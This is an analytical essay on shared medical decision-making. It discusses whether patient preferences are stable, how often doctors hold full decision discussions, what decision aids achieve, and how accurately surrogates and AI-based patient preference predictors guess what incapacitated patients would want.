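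*National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, by Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, used a long-running study of a representative sample of older Americans. Interviewers asked a random part of the sample about end-of-life treatment in 2012, and the whole sample in 2018. It reports that national preferences were stable. But national figures can stay level while individuals change in opposite directions, so a doctor can infer little from the national result alone about whether one patient still wants what they wanted six years ago.

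Whether a change of mind counts as a failure depends on what caused it. Murali and colleagues report that patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their minds, and in one study of heart failure they moved towards more aggressive treatment. Patients who felt hopeless tended to shift towards valuing quality of life over length of life. A separate study asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and mood. A patient who changes their mind during a bad night may change it back by morning, but a change made after learning the prognosis has usually improved the decision.

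Some patients change their minds too late. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon describe a 57-year-old with severe burns who agreed to the early procedures, then began refusing operations and even dressing changes, despite warnings that this would probably be fatal. The team, which included psychiatrists, never judged the patient suicidal, and the patient never expressed a wish to die. The patient regretted refusing treatment shortly before dying of infections. It might have helped if the team had asked again a week earlier, but the patient might have given the same answer.

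### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that for some choices even a calm and well-informed person cannot know how much they would value the outcome. She introduces the argument in *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), with an imaginary offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted and say they love it. But they also say that a human cannot understand what it is like, and they are now judging it as vampires.

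An experience is epistemically transformative if a person cannot know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about. Paul calls an experience transformative when it is both. Her medical case is a man, deaf from birth, who has built much of his life around the Deaf community and is considering a cochlear implant, a device that could let him hear. Her argument has two steps:

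1. The man does not know what hearing would be like for him, so he cannot give that outcome a utility, and the expected-utility formula has no number to work with.
2. Hearing may change his values. He might now prefer to stay deaf and later, as a hearing person, be glad that he had the implant. He would then have to decide which set of values should count.

Paul suggests that he can still decide by asking whether he wants to discover who he would become. This question is sensible for an implant he can safely decline. It is less useful to the patient with tongue cancer, for whom avoiding the new experience might have meant dying of the disease.

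Mathony and Messerli (2024), in *Transformative experiences, cognitive modelling and affective forecasting*, tested the claim that transformative experiences are especially hard to imagine. If they were, people should predict their feelings about them less accurately than their feelings about ordinary events. Mathony and Messerli sorted 84 studies of affective forecasting by the kind of experience involved and compared the average errors. People overestimated the effect on their happiness by almost the same amount for both kinds, 0.705 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.696 for the others.

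This is good evidence that transformative choices are not uniquely unpredictable, at least in their effects on happiness. It answers the second step of Paul's argument less well, because the deaf man might correctly predict that the implant would make him happier and still not want to become someone who valued the Deaf community less.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a way to handle that conflict. As Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, explains, he treats it like a choice that affects several people, and aims for the most value across present and future selves. Suppose the man now gives life without hearing a utility of 0.8 and life with hearing 0.5, but with the implant would come to give life with hearing 0.9. If his present values have weight w, then

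value of the implant = w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × 0.9

If he declines and his values stay the same, the value is 0.8. The implant is better only if w is below 0.25, so he should decline unless he gives his future values more than three times the weight of his present ones. These figures are invented, and to use real ones he would need to estimate how he would value hearing. The method makes the conflict between his present and future values clear, but he has to choose w, and that choice also depends on what he values.

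Doctors can obtain valid consent without solving this problem. As a post on a BMJ blog points out, informed consent has "never required individuals to know exactly who they will become". But shared decision-making is also supposed to find the treatment that fits the patient's values, and here it is unclear which values those are.

### Discovered or constructed values

A doctor who asks what matters to a patient may be trying to discover values the patient already has or helping the patient form them. Of the doctors Emanuel and Emanuel describe, the interpretive doctor mostly does the first and the deliberative doctor does the second. The difference matters for any adviser that claims to understand patients better than they understand themselves. An adviser that is better at identifying values could help if patients already have them, but if patients form them while deciding, there may be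 none to identify yet.

Many end-of-life preferences are stable, which supports the view that patients discover their values rather than construct them when asked. People who keep refusing the same treatment for years, through changes in their health, are probably not inventing the answer each time. In one study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who wanted to die at home were the least likely to change their minds, and those with no clear preference at the start were the most likely. Some patients also know quickly what they want. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon describe a 50-year-old who lost a finger to a circular saw and turned down complex surgery to reattach it, because they "can't be bothered" with months of rehabilitation and wanted to get back to work. Three months later, the patient still thought the decision was a good one.

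The gambling experiments favour construction. If people had fixed preferences and only made random slips in reporting them, they would have switched in both directions about equally often, but they mostly switched in one. The wording of survival odds also shifts choices between surgery and radiation in a predictable direction. To defend fixed preferences, someone would have to say which way of asking reveals the true preference and which distorts it, and nobody has a convincing way to do that for the students' gambles.

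Murali and colleagues found in their studies that broad goals, such as extending life or reducing pain, changed about as often as preferences about particular treatments. This does not support combining the two views by supposing that people have lasting general values, such as independence, and construct only their specific preferences. The broad goals may have changed as often because a choice between longer life and comfort is too crude to capture what people care about most. How long a person has lived with a question is probably a better guide to whether they already have a view on it. Someone ten years into kidney disease is more likely to have a view of dialysis for an adviser to discover than someone diagnosed this week.

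In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI could help estimate what patients would want when they lack capacity and relatives and doctors disagree about continuing treatment. They also cite research in which only 70% of end-of-life preferences were stable. A system might learn from years of a woman's messages that she hated depending on other people. If she had never considered dialysis, it could only estimate what she would have decided, and the estimate might depend on how it assumed a doctor would put the question to her.

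Neither view of values is enough to show that someone else should choose. Suppose an adviser can discover that a patient cares more about independence than she has been able to say. While she has the capacity to make her own decisions, the adviser can tell her so, and she can agree or object. To justify choosing for her, the adviser would also have to show that whoever knows a person's values best may act on them. If she has not yet formed a preference, the adviser has no preference of hers to act on, and would have to choose using someone else's values. More time, or a conversation with people who have had the treatment, would help her more.

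Forecasting errors also do not settle whether patients know their own values, because an adviser can often correct such errors with information. For example, the adviser can tell a woman who is about to have a breast removed that others who had no reconstruction expected their quality of life to fall by almost 9 points, but it fell by less than 3. She may then decide against reconstruction, or she may still want it for reasons that a quality-of-life score does not measure.

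## How shared decision-making performs in practice

Doctors have to talk with patients to correct their forecasts and to do nearly everything else that advocates of shared decision-making ask. Researchers who listened to recordings of ordinary medical visits heard little of this kind of conversation. Trials are more encouraging, because patients who get help with a decision learn more and feel surer of their choice, though it is harder to tell whether they choose better.

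### Recordings of ordinary visits

*Informed Decision Making in Outpatient Practice* (Braddock, Edwards and colleagues, 1999) analysed recordings of 1,057 visits to 124 family doctors, internists and surgeons in Colorado and Oregon. The recordings came from a 1993 study of malpractice claims. They contained 3,552 decisions, and the researchers checked each one for up to seven elements of a proper discussion. For a basic decision, such as a blood test, the doctor only had to explain what it was for and either invite the patient to take part or ask what the patient thought. For a complex decision, such as an operation, the discussion had to include all seven elements.

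By this standard, 9% of the decisions were complete: 17% of the basic decisions, none of the 1,478 intermediate decisions (such as a change of medication), and only one of the 217 complex decisions.

| Element of the discussion | All decisions | Complex decisions |
|---|---|---|
| What the decision is about | 71% | 84% |
| The patient's preference | 21% | 27% |
| Alternatives | 11% | 30% |
| Pros and cons | 8% | 26% |
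| The patient's role in deciding | 6% | 18% |
| Uncertainties | 4% | 17% |
| Whether the patient has understood | 2% | 7% |

The researchers counted an element if anyone mentioned it at all, which made it easier to cover all seven in a visit of about 15 minutes. A doctor who asked "Does that sound reasonable?" got credit for exploring the patient's preference. The researchers also repeated the analysis with the basic standard for every decision. A doctor could then pass by telling a patient to take a new blood pressure pill and adding "Okay?", but only 20% of decisions passed. Doctors who had known their patients longer did not have significantly more complete discussions, though some omissions may have been harmless, since a doctor who has treated someone for years may already know what they want.

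More recent recordings show no improvement. UNC Health Care's *Doctor-patient discussions neglect potential harms of lung cancer screening, study finds* (2018) describes work by Alison Brenner and her colleagues on yearly lung scans for people who have smoked heavily. The scans find some cancers early enough to save lives, but most of the spots they show are harmless, and some patients have unnecessary invasive tests. In 2015 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began requiring a shared decision-making visit before it would pay for a first scan.

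Brenner's team searched a large database of recordings from 2014 to 2018 and found 14 conversations about starting screening. On average, the doctor spent 59 seconds on the subject in a 13-minute visit. Every doctor recommended the scan. None adequately explained false alarms, and none mentioned overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the patient. Seven of the patients had Medicare, and none of their conversations met its requirements. One doctor told a man that insurers now paid for the scan, offered to set it up and moved on.

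The team rated the conversations on a scale called OPTION, which covers 12 things a doctor should do, such as listing the options and checking that the patient has understood. Raters score each one from 0 to 4, then convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100. A doctor who did everything at the minimum acceptable level would score 50. The 14 conversations averaged 6, and the best scored 17.

Fourteen conversations are too few to describe American medicine, and some of these patients may have had a fuller discussion at another visit. But larger samples also show low scores. *To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making* reviews 21 studies of general practitioners with no special training. The median score was 16, and all but one study reported a score below 30. In *Shared decision-making performance of general practice residents*, 98 consultations between 2017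 and 2019 averaged 19 on a shorter version of the scale.

Patients and observers often see the same visits differently. *Shared Decision-Making (SDM) for Female SUI* compared observers' scores with patients' own ratings in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, where women were choosing treatment for urinary incontinence. When an observer's score was 10 points higher, the patient's rating of how much the doctor had shared the decision was only 0.7 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The women may have been generous to doctors they liked, or observers listening for particular behaviours may have missed what made the women feel involved. Either way, a patient's satisfaction is poor evidence that the doctor mentioned the alternatives.

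### What decision aids achieve

A decision aid states the decision, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps people think about which matter most to them. It is meant to supplement the talk with the clinician, according to Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*. An aid for Eddy's Mrs Smith would give her the screening figures and help her weigh them.

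Researchers have tested decision aids far more thoroughly than anything else in shared decision-making. The latest Cochrane review, Stacey and colleagues' *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), pooled 209 randomised trials covering 71 decisions and 107,698 participants. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than people who had usual care. They were also nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. They felt better informed and clearer about their own values. These findings are fairly secure, since the 104 trials new to the review had results in the same direction as the older ones.

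Decision aids have a less certain effect on the treatment people choose. In the 2014 edition of the review, people who used an aid were 21% less likely to choose major elective surgery and 13% less likely to choose a blood test for prostate cancer. In the 2017 edition, which drew on a few more trials, the reduction in surgery was 14%, and the range of uncertainty included no effect. In another pooled analysis, which covered only aids for elective surgery, the reduction was 3%, well within the range of chance. The early hope that informed patients would turn down a great deal of surgery now looks exaggerated. Fewer operations would not always be a good sign either, because a patient who had been needlessly afraid of surgery might learn from an aid that it was the better choice.

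### Whether choices match values

People who used a decision aid were 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, which is the result closest to the purpose of shared decision-making. Cochrane has only moderate confidence in this figure because it comes from 21 of the 209 trials.

To measure the match, researchers typically ask patients how they feel about an option, or how much they care about its various effects, and check whether the choice agrees with the answers. For the choice to count as informed, the patient must also know enough about the options. Combining the two requirements makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose that 80% of patients choose in line with their stated values, with or without an aid, but that the aid raises the share who pass the knowledge test from 40% to 70%. If the two are independent, then

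without the aid: 0.80 × 0.40 = 32% make an informed, matching choice

with the aid: 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% make an informed, matching choice

These invented figures give an improvement of exactly 75%, even though the aid does not bring choices any closer to patients' values. The real trials probably include both effects, but the combined score cannot separate them.

Patients' values are also hard to measure. Someone who has already decided on surgery may report caring a great deal about pain relief because it justifies the decision. A few rating scales may also leave out what matters most to a patient, such as being able to look after a husband with dementia. If decision aids had greatly improved the match between patients' values and their choices, people who used them might regret their decisions less, but Stacey and colleagues found no difference in regret across 22 trials. This is only weak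 evidence against the aids, because even a well-chosen operation can go badly and lead to regret.

### A trial of decisions about resuscitation

When people enter hospital, a doctor may ask whether staff should try to restart their heart if it stops. Fewer than 20% of hospital patients whose heart stops live to go home, and 40% of the survivors have substantial neurological damage, but patients often expect better odds. *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making in Code Status Discussions* (Becker, Gross and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a shared approach would change what patients chose.

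The trial randomly assigned 206 junior doctors on the general medical wards of six Swiss teaching hospitals to one of two one-hour workshops. One group practised shared decision-making with a checklist and a decision aid, which included a graph of likely outcomes and pictures of a patient undergoing resuscitation and another on a ventilator. An instructor then sat in on at least three of each doctor's conversations and gave feedback. The other group learned general communication skills. The researchers excluded patients for whom resuscitation was almost hopeless, so that either accepting or declining it would be reasonable.

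Of the 1,370 patients whose doctors had the shared decision-making training, 50.0% refused resuscitation, compared with 37.2% of the 1,293 patients in the other group. The trained doctors' patients averaged 14 on a 0-to-100 scale of uncertainty about the decision, compared with 22 in the other group, and answered more questions about resuscitation correctly. A month after the patients left hospital, the gap in refusals was still 11 percentage points.

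This is strong evidence that how doctors hold the conversation affects a life-and-death decision, but weaker evidence that the patients decided better. The main outcome was the share of refusals, and more refusals are an improvement only if the extra patients were turning down something they would not have wanted. The gain in knowledge suggests that many had overestimated their chances and corrected the mistake. But a picture of a patient on a ventilator can frighten as well as inform, and patients in the shared group reported feeling slightly more pressure (0.7 out of 10, compared with 0.4). The researchers did not record in detail what the doctors said or measure later regret, so they could not tell how much of the change came from better understanding and how much from fear or pressure.

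### Predictions for one patient

The Swiss doctors used a standard decision aid, but a computer can also estimate the odds for an individual. Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues tested such estimates in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (2021), with 129 people in Texas considering a knee replacement for advanced arthritis. Everyone received educational material. One group also answered questions about how much pain relief they wanted, how ready they were for a long recovery and how much surgical risk they would accept, then received a machine-learned estimate of their own chances of improvement and complications. That group averaged 69 out of 100 for decision quality, compared with 49 for the others. More of them had surgery (23% against 12%), but with so few patients the difference may be due to chance.

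Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, repeated the comparison with 201 patients. Those who had the full aid again scored higher on decision quality (84 versus 71), had less regret after six to nine months, and more often received the treatment they had wanted (91% versus 76%). The two groups had similar surgery rates and gave similar ratings of how far the surgeon had shared the decision.

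Neither trial can show whether the personal prediction helped, because patients received it together with the questions about their preferences. The prediction was useful but far from exact. Given one patient who benefited from surgery and one who did not, the program would give the first the better odds 77% of the time. In the second trial, patients with the full aid reported much healthier knees by the end, with scores of 70 out of 100 compared with 47, though about the same number in each group had surgery. A decision aid seems unlikely to improve knee health that much, so the groups may have differed in some other way.

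### How many patients want to decide

Many people want doctors to offer them choices even if they would leave the final decision to the doctor, though doctors sometimes defend not discussing options by saying that patients would rather not choose. In a 2002 survey of 2,765 American adults, 96% of those who answered wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion, and 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor, so at least 48% wanted both. Women, healthier people and those with more education were more likely to want an active role.

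These answers are consistent if, as Sandman and Munthe argued, taking part in the reasoning is different from making the final decision. Research on surgical patients supports this distinction. *Shared decision making in surgery*, a review, describes people with bowel cancer or back trouble who wanted detailed information but wanted the surgeon to decide. In one study of breast cancer, patients wanted guidance because they did not trust their own judgement. They still felt the surgeon's decisions were partly theirs, because they had discussed the decisions and could have refused.

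The share of patients who want to decide depends on what they are asked. According to *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries*, which defends patients' right to hand a decision over, 69% of about 2,000 Americans with chronic illnesses agreed with a statement that they preferred to leave decisions to their doctor. The statement did not mention deciding together. *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, found that most patients preferred a shared role. On average, 60% had the role they wanted, and the rest generally wanted more say than they got. Patients with cancer were more likely than others to want a passive role.

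Doctors cannot infer from such averages what an individual patient wants, so they have to ask. In a study by Braddock and colleagues, doctors discussed the patient's role in only 6% of decisions. Patients may not raise it themselves. In a 2012 study, 94% of participants said they would discuss their preferences with a doctor, but only 14% said they would voice disagreement.

### What more time could repair

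Doctors often blame a lack of time for not sharing decisions, with some justification. Brenner's co-author Daniel Reuland told UNC Health Care that patients facing complex decisions probably should not have to rely only on doctors with short visits and long agendas. In *Visual decision aids to support communication and shared decision-making*, kidney specialists averaged 42 minutes per consultation and involved patients more than clinicians treating arthritis, who averaged 12 minutes. But the two groups had also come to use the aids in different ways, so time may not be the reason.

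Other evidence suggests that time is only part of the problem. Braddock and colleagues found no significant link between the length of a visit and the completeness of its discussions. In the Cochrane trials, using a decision aid during a consultation added only a minute and a half. A doctor who doesn't use one probably has reasons other than time, such as habit or confidence that the scan is a good idea.

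An AI adviser with no other patients waiting could do much of what doctors leave out. It could explain overdiagnosis to a smoker, check that the smoker had understood, ask how much they wanted to be involved in the decision and return to the subject the next day. Trials of conversational AI need to test whether patients would use it that way. Even a leaflet improves patients' knowledge, so the largest gains should be there.

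Even with more time, the smoker would still have to see a doctor who may already have decided on the scan, and the smoker might be no more willing to disagree. Lack of time is also not the problem for a patient who wants someone else to take responsibility for a frightening choice. A longer conversation would not solve the problem of measurement either. After an hour with an adviser, a patient might know the odds of surviving resuscitation and feel certain about refusing it, but researchers would still need a way to tell whether the patient had corrected a mistake or been frightened by a picture.

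## Predicting what a patient would want

In about four-fifths of the decisions that Braddock and colleagues analysed, nobody discussed the patient's preferences. The doctor then had to guess them, as a relative must when the patient is unconscious. Researchers have measured how often these guesses are right, and some have begun building algorithms that might guess better.

### How well doctors guess

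Doctors can be badly wrong about their patients' priorities. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) reports that doctors believed 71% of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast a top priority, while only 7% of patients did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, compared with 59% of patients who did.

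Mulley and colleagues took these figures from an earlier study and don't give its size or the exact question. If patients could name only a few top priorities, many of the other 93% may still have cared about keeping the breast. The doctors would then have been wrong about how highly patients ranked it, but not about whether it mattered to them. Otto and colleagues found an error in the same direction in laryngeal cancer.

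Doctors usually don't find out when they misjudge what a patient wants. Mulley and colleagues imagine two women who have breast surgery they did not need. Linda, who is 58, turns out not to have cancer, because someone mixed up the biopsy results. The hospital opens an inquiry and Linda considers suing. Susan, who is 78, has cancer and also heart failure. After her mastectomy she talks to a friend who took hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else first, and realises she would have preferred that too. Susan tries to move on, and her doctor never learns of the mistake.

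The proposed remedy is a "preference diagnosis", an inference about what the patient would choose if fully informed. The doctor should set aside what he or she would do, make a provisional guess from data about similar patients, and then correct it by talking to the patient. Hardly any such data existed in 2012.

### How well relatives guess

Most research on predicting preferences concerns patients who cannot speak for themselves, such as those who are unconscious, and so cannot correct a wrong guess. Its results do not carry over directly to patients whom a doctor can ask.

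When a patient lacks the capacity to make a medical decision, a surrogate, often a relative, decides for them. The usual standard is substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. If a mother always said she did not want machines to prolong her death, her son should refuse a ventilator for her, even if he would accept one for himself.

Researchers test surrogates by giving them and the patients the same imaginary situations and comparing their answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices 68% of the time. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies of situations involving cognitive impairment, in which median accuracy was 71%, though individual results ranged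 from 33% to 100%.

People tend to overestimate how well they know their partner's medical wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 Swiss adults whose partners had answered the same survey. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment "rather" or "very" well. Yet 27% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation, and others did not know. People who felt more confident were somewhat more accurate.

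Evidence is mixed on whether discussing a patient's preferences in advance helps surrogates predict them. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had already discussed them were considerably more accurate, but Meier and colleagues cite later research in which earlier conversations made little difference. One possible reason is that surrogates often assume the patient wants what they would want themselves.

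### How a patient preference predictor works

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed giving surrogates a patient preference predictor (PPP), an algorithm that estimates a patient's treatment preference from data about similar people. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, describe how it would work:

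1. **Data:** Researchers ask a large, representative sample of people what treatment they would want in various situations, and record facts such as their age and sex.
2. **Training:** An algorithm learns which characteristics go with which answers.
3. **Query:** When a patient loses capacity, a doctor enters the patient's characteristics and the medical situation.
4. **Output:** The predictor gives a probability, such as a 70% chance that this patient would refuse tube feeding. The surrogate and the doctor consider it along with whatever else they know.

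The algorithm could use survey data like those in *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* (Vilpert, Meier and colleagues, 2023). In that survey, 1,430 people in Switzerland aged 58 or over were asked whether they would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. Other things being equal, women were 11 percentage points less likely than men to say yes. People aged 75 or over were 20 points less likely than those under 65, and people living without a partner were 8 points less likely than those living with one. An algorithm that added these differences together would rate an 80-year-old woman living alone as roughly 40 points less likely to want resuscitation than a 60-year-old man living with his wife.

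Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first patient preference predictor (PPP) to use machine learning. Their data came from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, which Vilpert and colleagues also used. One version of the predictor used only demographic data, another used information that a hospital would probably have on record, and a third used more detail about each person's preferences. They trained each version on four-fifths of the participants, used it to predict whether the remaining fifth wanted resuscitation, and repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three versions predicted participants' answers better than their partners did.

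The third version, which Starke and colleagues call "personalized", was still a population-based predictor. It used more facts about each person, but it relied on other people's answers to work out what those facts implied.

### Accuracy and the majority answer

Whether 70% is a good result depends on how much people disagree. Suppose 90 out of 100 patients would refuse a treatment. A program that always answers "refuse" is 90% accurate, although it uses no information about any patient and is wrong about all ten who would accept. A program that is right about 85 of the 100 sounds impressive but is less accurate.

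Almost 95% of the people in the Swiss couples would forgo life-prolonging treatment if doctors thought they were very unlikely to regain their mental capacity. Only 81% correctly predicted their partner's answer, so a stranger who always answered "forgo" would have done better.

People disagree more about resuscitation. Vilpert and colleagues found that 58.6% wanted it. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, which uses the same survey but weights the answers to represent the population, puts the figure at 65.2%. Always answering "yes" would therefore be right about 59% to 65% of the time. A predictor's real contribution is the share of the remaining errors that it avoids:

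share of errors avoided = (accuracy − baseline) ÷ (100% − baseline)

The best Swiss predictor avoids 29% of the baseline's errors (12.0 ÷ 41.4) if the baseline is 58.6% accurate, and 16% (5.4 ÷ 34.8) if it is 65.2% accurate. The exact baseline for Starke's participants may differ a little because they were not quite the same group. The predictor still improves on the baseline, but by much less than "70.6% accurate" suggests. The surrogates' 68% accuracy calls for the same caution because it is an average over 151 situations, and nearly everyone may have wanted the same thing in some of them.

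Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, though one could lead to the death of a man who wanted to live and the other could leave him with brain damage he dreaded. The predictor should therefore report its probability, as the radiologist should with an uncertain shadow on a scan.

### A predictor made from one person's records

Earp and colleagues begin with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a persistent vegetative state for six months. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A patient preference predictor (PPP) might show that most young women with her background would not want it. But S may have been unusual, so they propose a personalised patient preference predictor (P4), a language model tuned on one person's data to predict that person's treatment preferences.

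The data would include emails, blog posts, social media, health records and perhaps transcripts of conversations with doctors, used with permission from the patient or, failing that, her surrogate. Ideally, the patient would also have answered questions about treatment, or played games that made her trade one outcome against another, while she still had capacity.

Developers would start with an ordinary language model, which predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a text. They would then fine-tune it by training it further on S's material, so that its predictions move towards what she would write. They could give her health records more influence than her shopping history by training the model on them more times.

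The patient's family or doctors would then describe the situation and ask the P4 what she would want. It would predict which treatment she would prefer, and how certain and strong that preference was likely to be. It would also predict how she would want the decision made, for example whether her husband should have more say than her parents.

Nobody had built a P4 when Earp and colleagues proposed it in 2024. Their main technical evidence was that models tuned on their own writings, or on a philosopher's, could imitate the writer's style and arguments, which is very different from predicting a choice about tube feeding. They also argued that a P4 would need to be only somewhat better than chance to be useful, because surrogates' accuracy "seems to hover around chance". That standard is too low, because surrogates are right 68% of the time overall. Their argument is stronger for cases where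 it is medically unclear which treatment is best. They cite evidence that surrogates do barely better than chance in these cases, which are the ones where a family would most want help.

### Simulating people from interviews

Much of the optimism about personalised prediction comes from a 2024 study by the computer scientist Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it predict each person's answers to a survey. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a later defence of the P4 by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), cites this study as showing an accuracy of about 85%.

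The 85% figure is relative to people's own consistency. The simulations matched about 69% of participants' answers, while participants matched about 81% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later (69 ÷ 81 ≈ 0.85). This is a reasonable way to judge a simulation, since it can hardly be expected to predict answers that people would change within two weeks. But a doctor who wants to know how often a prediction will be wrong needs the 69%. The survey was also mostly about social attitudes, and people may be more or less predictable when deciding whether to stay on a ventilator.

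Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that Park and colleagues put each interview into the model's prompt, where the model could use it directly, rather than fine-tuning the model. Years of emails might not fit in a prompt, so their result provides little evidence about the method Earp and colleagues proposed.

Later tests have raised doubts about how well such simulations distinguish between individuals. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave several language models people's earlier survey answers and had them predict how the same people would answer 17 further tasks. Average accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, similar to Park's. But the correlation between predicted and actual answers to a given question was mostly below 0.3, where 1 would be perfect, and for about half of the tasks it was no better than a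 random baseline. The models could score well on accuracy by predicting what people in general would say, without identifying who would answer differently.

The simulated people were also more sensible than real ones. In a vaccine problem where about 45% of people typically refuse, the people simulated by five of the models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. A hospital that used these simulations to predict refusals would miss most of them. Personal information did help when it was relevant. In a test of personality, answers closely related to the trait being predicted were nearly as useful as everything known about the person, and far more useful than demographic facts. Zhang and Ma did not test the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

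A language model may not be the best tool for predicting a person's choices when examples of their own choices are available. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, and the models became little or no better at predicting that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time when people had to choose a patient, and 76% when they could also be undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information to make these predictions, but the language models failed to use it.

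Results for treatment choices were a little better. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4, a much older model, predicted patients' choices about 70% of the time from samples of their other answers. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

### An agent for care planning

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) tried personalised prediction on decisions about resuscitation. Fifteen adults in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, told an AI agent which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. For each scenario, they first decided whether they would want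 resuscitation, then saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons. They could also tell the agent what it had got wrong, and the program added their comments to the prompt for the next scenario.

Participants said they agreed with 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations (86.7%). NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a National University of Singapore project page, cites this figure as an early result for the P4. The figure includes 9 cases in which the participant had first chosen the opposite and agreed only after reading the agent's reasons. The agent's recommendation matched the participant's original choice in 56 of the 75 cases (75%).

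In the choices that Sim and colleagues published, the group's most common answer for each scenario matched 53 of the 75, or 71%. The agent matched only three more, and with 15 people the difference could easily be chance. The study was designed to find out how people would want to use such an agent, and it is better evidence about that than about accuracy.

The Singapore project has since moved towards patients who can still speak for themselves. NUS Medicine now describes the P4 as a "patient co-pilot" that suggests treatments, shows which values each suggestion is based on and points out inconsistencies. Unlike S, someone using it can say that a suggestion is wrong.

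### Whether a P4 is unnecessary or unhelpful

The inventors of the P4 want it to predict accurately and to base the prediction on the patient's own values. Marchegiani argues that it can do both only in cases where nobody needs it. The argument is a dilemma:

1. A patient's records either contain evidence of what the patient valued that bears on the decision, or they do not.
2. If they do, the family and doctors can look at the evidence itself, so the P4 is unnecessary. It is also worse than the originals, because fine-tuning strips out when the patient wrote something, to whom, and whether it was a joke.
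3. If they do not, the model fills the gap with general patterns from its original training, so the P4 is unhelpful. It may also mislead the family, because the answer sounds like the patient.

Suppose S once wrote "just unplug me" in a message. Her parents would give this little weight if she wrote it at 17 after a bad film, but a great deal if she wrote it last year after visiting her grandmother in a nursing home. A model tuned on her messages may learn the words but not the circumstances in which she wrote them.

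Marchegiani proposes a "patient preference retriever" instead. It would search the patient's records and show the relevant passages word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted by whether they support a treatment or count against it. The family and doctors would interpret them together.

The third step of the argument is convincing. A husband who reads a fluent answer in his wife's style cannot tell whether it came from something she believed or from what people generally write about tube feeding. Zhang and Ma's results suggest it would often be the second.

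The second step is weaker, because evidence can be available but hard to combine. S may have written hundreds of remarks about hating to ask for help, admiring an uncle who fought his illness to the end, or losing her faith. No single remark settles whether she would want tube feeding, but a close friend might form a view from all of them. A retriever could find these passages, but exhausted parents would still have to interpret them together, and relatives are not very good at this. A model might do it better, in which case the P4 would be both necessary and helpful. Tests so far have not shown that models have this ability.

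If a P4 displayed the passages next to its prediction, the family could check the evidence, though they could not be sure that the prediction came from it. Marchegiani notes that researchers do not yet have a practical way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer to particular pieces of personal data. The retriever has a milder version of the same problem because it also uses a language model, and the family would not know about a passage it missed or misfiled.

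### Replies to other technical critics

A month before Marchegiani's paper appeared, Earp and colleagues had answered several other critics, including Starke and Jox (2024). *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* had objected that language models give inconsistent answers and are sensitive to how a question is framed. Earp and colleagues accept this, but reply that people are sensitive to framing too, and that only experiments can show whether a P4 would do better or worse than relatives. Earp and colleagues also note the irony that Starke and Jox went on to build the Swiss predictor, which Earp and colleagues call "P4-like". That description is generous, because the predictor learned from a population and not from one patient's writing.

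The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raised the related problem that a question's politeness or word choice can change a model's answer. If "Would she want the tube?" and "Should we stop feeding her?" produce different predictions, it is unclear which one is the model's real prediction about S. Earp and colleagues suggest asking in several ways and combining the answers, which should make the prediction steadier but not necessarily correct.

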